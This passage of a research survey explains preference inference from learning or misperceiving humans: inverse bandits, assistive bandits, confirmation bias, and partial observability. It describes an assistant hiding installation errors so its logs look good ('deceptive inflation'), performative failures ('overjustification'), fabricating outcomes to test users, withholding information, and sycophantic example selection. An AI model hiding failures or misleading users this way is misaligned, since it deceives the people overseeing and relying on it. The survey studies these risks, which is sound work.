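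The proof for the hardest of the three targets also covers the easier two. If every guessed reward is within 0.01 of the true one, the option that looks best is at most 0.02 worse than the best, and the noisy policies are also close. So the observer succeeds on all three measures once she has tried everything. The conjectures for the easier two targets propose a better bound. For a single situation, the total divergence between the noisy policies would be at most of the order of $\beta\sqrt{|A|T}$. This bound would not include the factor $1/\kappa_t$ or require her to try every option first. A similar conjecture covers many situations. Such a bound would presumably also need some condition on how fast she learns, since an observer can't know her preferences long before she does.

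The factor $1/\kappa_t$ can be very large. With a β of 10, she would choose a canteen worth 0 only once in about 22,000 lunches, and the observer might wait decades for the first sign of how much she dislikes it. With a β of 1.39, the observer learns quickly because she keeps eating there, but she loses an average of 0.2 per lunch for the rest of her life, so she is not a no-regret learner.

### Knowing how she learns

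An observer that knows her learning method can get by with fewer mistakes. Guo and colleagues consider a learner who tries all her options in turn and drops one for good when its average reward falls too far behind the leader's. After $n$ tries of each, "too far" means

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

When she drops an option, the gap must be close to this margin, so an observer that knows the rule can calculate the gap from $n$. Over 100,000 rounds, she would drop a canteen worth 0 after about 92 tries and one worth 0.9 after about 9,200. Guo and colleagues have a similar method for learners who keep returning to options they are still uncertain about. If the observer knows the form of the rule but not its constants, it can still tell, for example, that one option is twice as far behind as another.

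They also prove that if she tries an inferior option $n$ times on average, no observer can guarantee an average error below $1/(16\sqrt n)$ when estimating that option's reward. With two options, halving the observer's error takes four times as much regret. A skilful learner gives up on bad options quickly, which makes her preferences harder to learn.

A person who is still learning also chooses partly at random. In *Thompson sampling*, a popular method of this kind, she picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given what she has seen so far. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) works backwards from these probabilities to her beliefs. The observer can calculate her uncertainty about an option from how often she has tried it, if it knows how uncertain she was at the start and how much the rewards vary. If she picks the bakery 84% of the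 time, she must think it is better by about one standard deviation of her uncertainty about the difference. If she picks it 99.99% of the time, a tiny error in the estimated probability changes the inferred difference a lot, so the method works only while she is still exploring. It also recovers only what she believes at the time, which may be wrong.

A learner's behaviour can reveal preferences that an expert's would not. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which one button usually produces an apple and another a banana, but the outcomes are sometimes swapped. If they are swapped half the time, the choice of button makes no difference. An expert knows this and presses at random. A beginner who likes apples presses the same button again after getting one, so an observer who sees the fruit can infer what she likes.

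Giles and Chan also tested four reward functions that lead to identical behaviour in a noisily rational expert, like those of the town lover and the country lover. A simulated learner's behaviour revealed which one she had. She began by valuing every action at zero, so the value of a situation, which has no effect on an expert's choices, affected whether she repeated an action or tried something new. This only works if the observer knows how she learns and what values she started with. In another test with 25 possible reward functions, an observer that assumed a learner was an expert gave the true function a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 attempts at the task. An observer with the right kind of learning model did much better, and a moderate error in one of the model's settings did little harm.

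### Helping someone who is learning

An assistant that can act has another way around the trade-off between the person's rewards and the information it gets. Chan and colleagues introduced the *assistive multi-armed bandit* in 2019, a model in which a person repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) In each round she asks for an option, and the assistant gives her either that one or another. She then sees which option she got and its reward. The assistant sees her requests but never the rewards.

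If she already knew what she liked and made only random mistakes, the assistant could give her whatever she had asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that it would then make only a finite number of mistakes on average, however long they played. The same policy can fail badly if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows that tea is fairly good and has never had coffee, which she would usually love. If her first coffee is bad, she asks for tea from then on, the assistant brings it, and neither of them learns that she would usually prefer coffee.

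The assistant can avoid this by exploring on her behalf. It occasionally gives her each option regardless of what she asks for, and does so less often over time. Otherwise it gives her the option she has requested most. If she asks most often for the option with the best average so far, the pair will eventually choose the best option almost every time.

### Why the best learner may not be the easiest to help

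Suppose each reward is either good or bad, and she follows a rule called *win-stay-lose-shift*. She asks for the same option again after a good result and a different one after a bad result. On her own she does poorly. With two options that are good 80% and 40% of the time, she leaves the better one after a fifth of her tries and the worse one after three-fifths. She therefore spends a quarter of her time on the worse option and never improves, losing an average of 0.1 per round compared with always choosing the better one.

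The same rule is ideal when she has an assistant. If she asks for the option she has just had, the result was good, and if she asks for anything else, it was bad. The assistant therefore learns every reward as if it had received it directly, and can use the best known strategy for exploring. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can do as well as the best possible player acting alone. In the café example she could reveal her preferences only by eating a worse lunch, but here a request doesn't commit her to a worse option, because the assistant doesn't have to grant it.

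The tests used simulated people, with four options and 50 rounds. The win-stay-lose-shift player with an assistant had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best player without one. The table shows how much reward each kind of learner gained from an assistant that knew her method, and from one that assumed she already knew what she liked.

| How she learns | Assistant that knows her method | Assistant that thinks she already knows what she likes |
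|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Upper credible limit, a model of how people choose | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Best average so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The loss in the first column of the last row comes from imperfect training, since the assistant could have avoided any loss by granting every request. A better-trained assistant would do about as well with this player as with the win-stay-lose-shift player. The result for Thompson sampling is more informative because this method is much better than win-stay-lose-shift over a long period, yet its random choices make it hard for an assistant to tell what the player has experienced.

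Chan and colleagues measured this with *mutual information*, the number of bits her requests reveal about which option is best. They prove that with four options, an assistant can't keep its error rate to 10% unless her requests reveal at least 0.8 bits. Across 12 variants of these strategies, players whose first five requests revealed more had lower regret with an assistant (a correlation of −0.82).

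The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift depends on the assistant being able to override her. In another version, the assistant either acts itself or lets her act, and when she acts, her choice takes effect. Her signals again reduce reward, so the rule is less attractive. The trained assistant first tried the options for her, then let her choose for a while to see what she had learned, and finally kept choosing the option she seemed to like best.

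The assistant also needs the right model of how the human learns. An assistant trained with the Gittins player made the win-stay-lose-shift player worse off by 2.21. An assistant trained with the player who usually picks the option with the best average so far helped all four weaker learners, though most gained less than they did from an assistant trained for their own way of learning. None of these players were real people, but one was based on human behaviour, and it was the only one that gained from an assistant that ignored learning. Ignoring learning may therefore do less harm in practice than most of the table suggests.

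An assistant that decides what a human tries also affects what she can learn about her own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) shows that people learn most about their tastes from trying goods one at a time. If she always has coffee with cake, she can't tell which she enjoys, and a company that chooses the combinations can speed up her learning or mislead her. *Beyond expert users* (2026) models someone who talks to an AI agent before buying and judges its proposal only on the features she has formed preferences about by then. If the agent's score depended on that judgement alone, it might score higher by never mentioning a feature that would put her off.

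## A human who misperceives outcomes

The newcomer with two cafés can tell whether she enjoyed her lunch, so the more she eats out, the better she knows what she likes. Some outcomes are harder to judge. A man who sleeps badly and is trying two herbal teas may misjudge how well he slept. If he makes the same error every time, more experience won't correct him, and an assistant that learns from his choices may repeat his mistake.

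Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that an assistant that sees only a human's choices can't discover that he misperceives their results if the misperception is of a fixed kind. If the misperception depends on what he already believes, the assistant can discover it by deliberately making some of his choices fail.

Their model assumes that he wants to sleep well, not merely to think that he did. This normative assumption seems right for sleep, but it would make less sense for the taste of a lunch, where the outcome is his impression of it.

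### Choosing by Thompson sampling

Suppose camomile gives him a good night with probability 0.5 and valerian with probability 0.8, but he doesn't know this. Biechy and colleagues assume that he chooses by Thompson sampling. His belief about each tea is a *beta distribution*, Beta(α, β), which has a mean of α/(α + β) and narrows as α and β grow. Each night he perceives as good adds 1 to α for the tea he drank, and each night he perceives as bad adds 1 to β. Each evening he draws one success rate at random from his belief about each tea and drinks the one with the higher draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns that this draw of a possible success rate is often confused with a prediction of whether tonight will be good or bad.

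If he starts with a Beta(1, 1) belief about each tea, he considers every success rate equally likely. After two good nights and one bad one with camomile, his belief about its success rate is Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6. The draw for camomile then exceeds the draw for the untried valerian with probability 0.6, so he tries valerian with probability 0.4. As he gathers evidence, he gradually settles on the tea that seems better.

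### Two kinds of misperception

With a *fixed distortion*, he perceives a good night as good with probability $u$ and a bad night as good with probability $v$, whatever he believes about the tea. Accurate perception means $u=1$ and $v=0$.

With *confirmation bias*, the distortion depends on $m$, his current estimate of the tea's success rate. He always recognises a good night. He perceives a bad night as good with probability at least $\gamma m$, where γ is above 0 and at most 1, and he recognises it as bad with probability at most

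$$C(1-m)^p,\qquad C>0,\ p>1$$

The surer he is that the tea works, the fewer failures he notices. One set of simulations used $C = 1$ and $p = 2$. With those values, he notices 25% of the bad nights if he thinks the tea works 50% of the time, and 1% if he thinks it works 90% of the time.

In both cases he draws the correct conclusions from what he perceives. He reasons perfectly well from bad data.

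### A biased man and a different world

Let μ be a tea's true success rate. Under a fixed distortion, the rate he perceives is

$$\nu=u\mu+v(1-\mu)$$

If $u$ is 0.9 and $v$ is 0.3, camomile's true rate of 0.5 becomes a perceived rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60, and valerian's 0.8 becomes 0.78. Suppose a second man perceives every night accurately, but the teas work for him on 60% and 78% of nights. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the two men start with the same beliefs, their choices have the same probabilities over any number of nights.

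The proof goes night by night. Each man has a record $g$ of the teas he has drunk and how he perceived each night. On the first evening both records are empty. Suppose that by some later evening, every possible record is as likely for one man as for the other. Men with the same record have the same beliefs, so each of them picks tea $k$ with the same probability $\pi(k\mid g)$. Each then perceives a good night with probability $\nu_k$, the biased man because of his distortion and the accurate man because that is the true rate. So for both men, the probability of having record $g$ and then adding tea $k$ and result $y$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) is

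$$P(g)\,\pi(k\mid g)\,\nu_k^{\,y}(1-\nu_k)^{1-y}$$

The records therefore have the same probabilities for both men the next evening, and every evening after that. Adding up these probabilities over all the results each man might have perceived gives the probabilities of his choices, so these are also the same for both men.

An assistant that starts with even odds between the two men will still have even odds after a thousand nights. No method of telling them apart does better than a coin toss. If a method labels the accurate man as biased with probability $q$, it also labels the biased man as biased with probability $q$, so it misses his bias with probability $1-q$. At least one of these two error probabilities must be one half or more. The argument works for any rule that chooses from the man's own record, including Thompson sampling.

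Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result requires a completely unknown planner. Here the assistant knows how the man learns and chooses, and the only unknowns are $u$, $v$ and the teas' success rates.

In simulations, Biechy and colleagues tested whether several classifiers could tell biased people from accurate ones using up to 800 choices per person. The classifiers' accuracy was 0.500, as the theorem implies. An observer that also saw the real outcomes could tell the two groups apart. So an assistant that knew from clinical trials how well the teas work could rule out the world in which they work on 60% and 78% of nights.

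Watching many people who drink the same teas might also reveal the true rates, if most of them perceive the outcomes accurately. It wouldn't help if the teas' success rates could vary from person to person in any way, because a population of biased people would then look like an unbiased population with different success rates.

### When the bias changes his favourite

The formula for the perceived rate can also be written as

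$$\nu=v+(u-v)\mu$$

If $u$ is greater than $v$, a tea that works better also seems to work better. The man will end up drinking valerian, and an assistant that brings him his favourite will be right without knowing about the bias. He takes longer to settle on it, because the gap between the teas looks like 0.18 instead of 0.3. By the standard formula for Thompson sampling, in the long run he will drink camomile about 2.7 times as often as a man who perceives outcomes accurately.

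The smaller gap can still mislead an assistant when his choice also depends on something else. Suppose valerian tastes so bad that he would only drink it if it raised his chance of a good night by at least 0.2. It raises it by 0.3, but he perceives a gain of only 0.18 and goes back to camomile. The assistant can't tell whether valerian helps him too little or he underestimates how much it helps.

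If $v$ is greater than $u$, the ranking reverses. This might happen to someone who reads the chart from his sleep tracker upside down. With $u$ at 0.3 and $v$ at 0.8, camomile seems to work on 55% of nights and valerian on 40%, so he settles on camomile. An assistant that follows his choices will bring him the worse tea every night, which lowers his chance of a good night by 0.3, and it will never find a reason in his behaviour to stop. If $u$ equals $v$, both teas seem equally good and he learns nothing about them.

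An assistant that knew $u$ and $v$ could recover the true rate from the perceived rate $\nu$ as $(\nu-v)/(u-v)$. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (2017) studies learners that know exactly how their feedback is distorted. The distortion is deliberate, as when survey respondents randomise their answers to protect their privacy.

### The confirmation trap

Under a fixed distortion with $u$ above $v$, the man eventually finds the better tea, but with confirmation bias he may never find it. Suppose his initial belief about camomile is Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3, and $C$ is 1 and $p$ is 2. If his first night on camomile is bad, he notices with probability 1/9. If he perceives it as good, his estimate rises to 3/4, and he would notice a bad second night with probability 1/16. The probability falls to 1/25 if he perceives the second night as good too, and so on. These probabilities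 shrink so quickly that if he drank camomile every night for ever, he would have an 82% chance of never noticing a bad night, even though half the nights would be bad.

He could still escape by drawing a higher success rate for valerian one evening. The chance of this also shrinks as he grows surer of camomile. After $n$ nights it is at most of the order of $n^{-\beta}$, where β is the second number in his belief about valerian. If β is above 1, the chances add up to a finite total. Let $q_n$ be his chance of switching after $n$ nights that all seemed good, and $e_n$ his chance of noticing a bad night if he stays. The probability that he drinks camomile for ever and thinks it works every time is

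$$\rho=\prod_{n=0}^{\infty}(1-q_n)(1-e_n)$$

The product is above zero because both sets of chances have finite sums. Biechy and colleagues call this outcome a *confirmation trap*. If camomile is worse than the best option by Δ, his expected regret after $T$ nights is at least $\rho\Delta T$, so it grows linearly. Without the bias, it would grow only logarithmically.

In one simulation, 4,000 people chose among four options that succeed 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Of these people, 1,824 got stuck on the first option. By round 1,000, the biased group had 17 times the regret of people with the same starting beliefs and accurate perception. The starting beliefs made the trap likely, since everyone began by thinking that the first option worked two-thirds of the time and the others only a quarter of the time. The trap doesn't require the options to have similar success rates. In a test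 with two options that succeed 30% and 70% of the time, 79% of people who started with strong doubts about the better option never left the worse one.

Nobody has shown whether an assistant could detect confirmation bias by watching choices alone. A trapped man drinks camomile every night, just as he would if it were a perfect remedy. A related bias can't be detected from choices. Suppose every night is bad, but he perceives each one as good with a probability equal to his current estimate of that night's tea's success rate. The results he perceives then have the same probabilities as those of an accurate man whose teas have success rates drawn at random from the biased man's initial beliefs. An assistant that knows no more about the teas than the biased man did at the start can't tell the two men apart. When he is nearly certain, however, this bias is slightly weaker than the definition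 of confirmation bias requires, so it doesn't settle whether confirmation bias itself can be detected.

### Making his choices fail

To solve this problem, Biechy and colleagues propose that the assistant intervene on the outcomes. The assistant keeps the options the same but makes one of them fail several times in a row, whereas Amin and Singh's observer changes a rational agent's environment and sees what the agent chooses.

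Suppose the man's belief about camomile is Beta(5, 1), with a mean of 0.83, and the assistant secretly makes camomile fail 16 times. If he perceives accurately, his belief becomes Beta(5, 17), with a mean of 0.23, and he will probably try something else. If he has a strong confirmation bias, he perceives 16 successes, his belief becomes Beta(21, 1), with a mean of 0.95, and he asks for more camomile. The assistant can therefore infer from his next free choice whether he has the bias.

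In the simulations, the assistant needed 16 rounds to tell the two apart with 95% accuracy when it also forced people to keep choosing the option, and 27 rounds when it had to wait for them to choose it themselves. The theorem guarantees this accuracy only after 260 rounds, so its bound is very conservative. Although slower, waiting reduced the average number of forced failures for people with accurate perception from 16.1 to 9.6, because they soon gave up on the option.

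The same test can miss a fixed distortion. Suppose $v$ is 0, so the man overlooks some good nights but recognises every bad one. He perceives a forced failure as a failure, as the accurate man in the other world does. On all other nights, both perceive successes at the rate ν. The proof of their equivalence therefore still holds, and no number of forced failures will distinguish the two men. Forced successes would, because only the biased man would miss some of them.

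If $v$ is above 0, forced failures do have some effect. With $v$ at 0.3, the biased man would perceive about five of the 16 failures as successes, and his estimate would be near 0.45 instead of 0.23. But Biechy and colleagues do not prove a theorem about how well this works.

| | Fixed distortion | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watching choices | Cannot reveal it | Open |
| Forcing failures | Reveals nothing if $v=0$; open if $v>0$ | Reveals it if he is already confident enough |

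### How strong the bias is in people

The 16-round result applies to simulated people with an extreme bias, who misread more than 99.9% of the forced failures. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that people misread about 89% of failures at first, the version of the test that waits for them to choose had not reached the same accuracy after 600 rounds. All the people were simulated, and the closest to a real user was Qwen3-4B, a small language model. When given a description of a good track record, it labelled at most 35% of failures as successes.

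*Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) reports evidence of a milder bias in humans. Two groups of 20 people chose repeatedly between two symbols that sometimes paid a reward. People learned more from good results than from bad ones for the symbol they had chosen. The second group also saw what the other symbol would have paid, and they learned more from its bad results than from its good ones. In both cases, people gave more weight to results that supported their choice.

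Researchers disagree about how much of this confirmation bias is real. The model used to measure it assumes that people learn at a constant speed, but an ideal learner slows down as evidence builds up. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, fitted the model to simulated learners with no bias, and it classified them as biased. Confirmation bias and a declining speed of learning both make people switch less often, and the model attributed this to bias because it did not include the decline. Cecchi and Palminteri replied in *Genuine Learning Biases Persist After Accounting for Temporally Decreasing Learning Rates* that the bias remained in six datasets when they allowed learning to slow down. Godara (2026), in *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri*, answered that they had tested only one form of slowing down. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* found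 that a habit of repeating earlier choices accounts for some of the apparent bias but not all of it. People probably have some confirmation bias, but its size is uncertain even though these experimenters saw every outcome.

The bias in these experiments would not create a permanent trap. In the fitted model, every failure lowers a person's estimate by a fixed fraction. If successes count three times as much as failures, an option that works half the time will seem to work about 75% of the time, but a long enough run of failures will still make her avoid it. Experiments on pain and mental effort come closer to the trap because expectations affect the experience itself. According to *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, this effect alone only slows learning, but together with a tendency to discount contrary evidence, it can keep beliefs from ever becoming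 accurate.

### Honest evidence in place of forced failures

Biechy and colleagues don't recommend using their test on real people. They write that fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited", and that even 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and make them lose trust in the assistant. The test could also give the wrong answer, because a man who keeps drinking camomile after 16 bad nights may just like the taste. The researchers want any real study to have participants' consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that participants can check.

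A sleep tracker could provide such evidence. The assistant can't see the real outcomes, so it forces failures to know what happened. If the man agrees to share his tracker's data, the assistant will know about every real failure, and camomile fails one night in two on average. The assistant can also ask him each morning how he slept. If he reports 18 of 20 good nights as good, and 6 of 20 bad nights as good, then $u$ is about 0.9 and $v$ about 0.3. If he misreports more bad nights as he grows more confident in a tea, he has a confirmation bias. This method works for both kinds of misperception, including the fixed distortion that forced failures can't detect. Biechy and colleagues rule out such reports in their model, partly because an assistant that listens to a biased user may reinforce the bias.

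Without his reports, the assistant could test the man's beliefs by offering him an alternative. Godara suggests ending an experiment with a new option whose success rate lies between what a biased person and an unbiased person would believe about an old one. If camomile works on half of nights and the man is in a confirmation trap, he may believe that it works on 95% of them. He will then turn down a tablet that works on 70% of nights, which a man with accurate beliefs would take. Godara proposes that people learn about the new option by trying it, but someone who misperceives results might misjudge the tablet too, so it would be better to show him trial results. The assistant must also know how well camomile works and whether the man minds taking tablets.

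An assistant can also use true information to learn how readily someone changes his mind. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, study people who move only part of the way from their old belief to the one the evidence supports. Suppose the man thinks there is a 30% chance that valerian would suit him, and he would switch to it at 50%. The assistant gives him a test that is always positive for people valerian suits and positive for 18% of the others, and tells him so. A positive result should raise his estimate to 70%. He will then switch if he goes more than half of the way and not if he goes less, so his choice shows which he did. The method can't measure how stubborn he is if he goes less than about 29% of the way, because even proof that valerian suits him would leave him below 50%. Chen and colleagues assume that the observer knows his starting belief and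 what he wants, and they conjecture that the task is impossible without this knowledge.

*Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) describes an assistant meant to both discover and correct people's misperceptions. It watches people perform tasks, asks afterwards what they were trying to do, and infers what they believed at each moment. It then changes what they see to make their beliefs accurate. In a study with 12 people, one task was to land a simulated spacecraft. The assistant learned to exaggerate the tilt indicator, and people landed better, possibly because they tend to underestimate tilt. Because the assistant corrects people's beliefs by showing them a false reading, they should agree to it beforehand. Car makers disclose a similar problem by engraving a warning on side mirrors that objects may be closer than they appear.

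Even true evidence can mislead a person if the assistant selects it to fit what they already think. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tended to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. A chatbot then gave them more examples.

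| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random from those that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to support the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| The chatbot's own choice, without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

This suggests showing the sleeper the tracker's whole record instead of only the worst nights. He may not welcome it. In the experiment, 16.1% of people who saw random examples left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples supported their guesses.

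## A human who sees only part of what happens

The man with the sleep tracker misjudged nights he had lived through, but someone who hands work to an assistant may not see the outcome at all. If a software agent sets up her computer, she may read only its log, and any feedback she gives is about what she thinks happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what such feedback reveals about her preferences. An assistant that takes her judgements at face value may learn to make its work look good instead of doing it well. An assistant that knows exactly how she forms her beliefs can avoid this mistake, but it still can't always work out what she wants.

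### Judging by the log

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers, which are worth 1 to the user. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also turn off error messages before trying, and we can suppose a hidden failure is 1 worse for the user than a visible one.

| After the drivers | Return | What she sees next in the log |
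|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops | 1 | Nothing |
| CUDA fails, errors off | −5 | Nothing |
| CUDA fails, errors on | −4 | An error |
| CUDA installs, errors off | 11 | Success |
| CUDA installs, errors on | 11 | Success |

The *return* is the total discounted reward from a whole course of events. Lang and colleagues assume that the human compares logs by the return she expects given her beliefs, which may be inaccurate, and that she is noisily rational about these expected returns. If she sees nothing after the drivers and thinks there is a probability $h$ that the assistant hid a failure, her expected return for the log is $1-6h$.

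The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback assumes that people see everything they judge. When $h$ is 0.5, a hidden failure looks worth −2 and a visible one −4, so the assistant learns to turn off the error messages. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, and in this example it can happen whenever $h$ is below 5/6.

A more suspicious user can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. Trying is then worth −2.5 on average, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. But if $h$ is 0.9, stopping looks to the user as if it is worth −4.4, and the assistant learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, with the errors on, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up reward to make a better impression. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happens fully determines what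 the user sees, and training favours a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy must involve at least one of these two faults.

Neither problem would arise if the human knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, which few users could do. Her judgements would then be right on average, even if she saw none of what happened.

### What her feedback leaves open

Now suppose the assistant knows her beliefs. Let $B(\xi\mid o)$ be the probability she gives to the course of events $\xi$ after seeing $o$, and let $G(\xi)$ be its return. She values what she sees at

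$$(BG)(o)=\sum_{\xi}B(\xi\mid o)\,G(\xi)$$

and chooses between any two logs by the Boltzmann rule. As with the two cafés, an assistant that knows β can work out the difference between two of these values from how often she prefers each. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine $BG$ up to a constant, and they reveal nothing else about $G$.

Suppose another return function $\tilde G$ would lead to the same choices. Then $B(\tilde G-G)$ must equal some constant $c$ for everything she might see. Her probabilities add up to 1, so $B$ leaves constants unchanged, and we can subtract $c$ from both sides to get

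$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad BG'=0$$

The constant doesn't affect which policy is best. $G'$ can be any change that averages to zero under her beliefs, whatever she sees, and that some reward function could produce. The second condition is needed because a return is a sum of rewards for the situations along the way. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the *ambiguity*. If the ambiguity contains only zero, her feedback determines the return up to a constant.

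In the CUDA example, the ambiguity includes more than zero. The two kinds of success look the same to her. Suppose that when she sees a success, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the error messages were off. Her feedback then reveals only

$$0.2\,G(\text{errors off})+0.8\,G(\text{errors on})=11$$

The true return is 11 in both cases, but returns of 51 with the errors off and 1 with them on would fit the feedback equally well. An assistant that infers the latter values will turn off the error messages before every attempt, even though it has a perfect model of her beliefs, and no amount of feedback on these logs would correct it.

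In another of their examples, two outcomes look the same to her, but her feedback still determines the return. The assistant installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a mathematics library for it. She sees an error when the NumPy installation fails but nothing when it succeeds, so if she sees nothing after Python, the assistant may have stopped or installed NumPy. Suppose Python is worth 1, NumPy 5 and a failed attempt −1, and she considers the two explanations equally likely. Her feedback then implies a value of 3.5 for this log, the average of 1 for Python alone and 6 for both.

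The assistant can separate the two by using logs that she understands fully. Returns are sums, so a failed attempt at NumPy costs the same with or without Python, and

$$G(\text{Python, stop})=G(\text{Python, NumPy fails})-G(\text{NumPy fails without Python})+G(\text{nothing})$$

The right-hand side is 0 − (−1) + 0 = 1. If stopping is worth 1 and the average is 3.5, installing NumPy as well must be worth 6. The same method can't separate the two kinds of CUDA success, because no log lets her tell them apart. The method would also fail for NumPy if she minded a failure more after Python was installed, since the rewards would no longer add up in this way.

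Lang and colleagues tested four versions of these examples with a simulated human. Ordinary training never found the best policy. A learner given the human's beliefs found it in three of the four versions. In one of those three, the feedback had left some ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

Nobody knows a real person's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the correct beliefs leave no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. In the NumPy example, an assistant that assumes she gives a silent installation a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5 will value it at about 5.2 instead of 6. More feedback won't remove this error. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, find the same problem for a learner that works out beliefs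 about a hidden situation from an imperfect model of the world. Seeing more comparisons shrinks part of their bound on the learner's error, but not the part that comes from wrong beliefs.

### Beliefs about features

People don't assign a probability to every possible course of events, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. In Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, the human instead forms beliefs about a list of features that matter to her. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is really present, $\varepsilon(o)$ how strongly she believes it is present, and $w$ how much she values each one. Then

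$$G(\xi)=\lambda(\xi)\cdot w,\qquad \text{her rating of } o=\varepsilon(o)\cdot w$$

The main theory assumes that she can give each observation an exact rating, and that the assistant knows both λ and ε.

Suppose a human is rating computer code and misses a security vulnerability in one block. She thinks the block is valid code and gives it a 2. If she never notices a vulnerability in any block, her ratings don't depend on how she feels about vulnerabilities, and an assistant could even conclude that she likes them. But suppose she also sees a similar block, notices its vulnerability, and rates the block −8. An assistant that knows what she noticed each time can infer that a vulnerability is worth −10 to her, and correct the rating of the first block from 2 to −8.

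More generally, Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains if the true features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the features she believes are present in the things she rates. She can therefore be wrong about many individual cases, but she has to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time. Prior knowledge of her values can make up for some missing ratings. For instance, if we know she doesn't care whether a scene is mirrored, her rating of one scene also applies to its mirror image.

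In place of her exact list of features, the assistant can use any model that can represent every combination of returns and ratings that hers could and that leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal activations of a capable AI model. One copy would read the full record of what happened, while another would read only what she saw and make the same mistakes as her. Developers would fit $w$ to her ratings using the second copy's activations, then apply it to the first copy's.

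This works only if one linear translation from the activations to her features is correct for both copies. Lang and Forré haven't tested the proposal, and they call giving the second copy her blind spots "the most speculative part" of it. They consider telling that copy to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version. But a model that imitates a person's answers may still represent the truth internally. If so, in the code example, its activations would encode the vulnerability she missed, and fitting her rating of 2 to them would underestimate how much she dislikes vulnerabilities.

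### When she acts on what she sees

So far, the human has only given feedback. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which she also acts, and in which each player may see only part of what happens. Because the human acts on what she sees, an assistant that shares her reward has a reason to reveal its failures. Suppose the assistant's attempt to install CUDA succeeds half the time, and she must decide whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she should not run it, since running it would average −0.5 and not running it gives 0. With a log, she can skip the experiment when the installation has failed and average 0.5, so the assistant should turn logging on.

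Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant *interferes* with the human's observations when it chooses an action that gives her less information than another action with the same rewards and the same effects on the world. One signal gives her less information than another if she could produce it from the other by discarding or blurring parts. They prove that if the assistant sees nothing that she doesn't, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. A perfectly rational human loses nothing by getting more information, because she can always ignore it.

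An assistant may have to interfere with what the human sees when it knows something she doesn't. Suppose she can see which of ten versions of CUDA are available, but only the assistant knows which are compatible with her other software. If all it can do is remove versions from her list, it should remove the incompatible ones. She can then pick any version on the list. If she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is never necessary if we judge it by the assistant's whole policy instead of by single actions.

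The assistant could leave the list alone if it could tell her which versions work. The theorem that shows this assumes that reading messages takes her no time or effort and that she understands them.

### When she makes random mistakes

If the human is noisily rational, the assistant may also have a reason to withhold information from her, even when it knows nothing that she doesn't. Suppose she is choosing between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A summary would tell her which is better, and the full manual would also tell her by how much. With a β of 1, she chooses as follows.

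| What she reads | How often she picks the worse setting | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 27% if the gap is 1, 0.1% if it is 7 | 3.86 |
| Summary | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The assistant should therefore give her the summary. Emmons and colleagues attribute this to the manual being more complicated and easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include its length. The summary does better only because a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when she knows that little is at stake. Someone who made no mistakes would get 4 with either, and someone who chose almost at random would do better with the manual. The example is therefore weak evidence that real people would benefit from seeing less.

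### Hiding something to learn what she wants

An assistant may also interfere to find out the human's preferences. Here Emmons and colleagues assume that she *acts naively*, meaning that when her choice doesn't change the state of the world, she chooses the option with the highest immediate reward and won't give up reward to send a signal.

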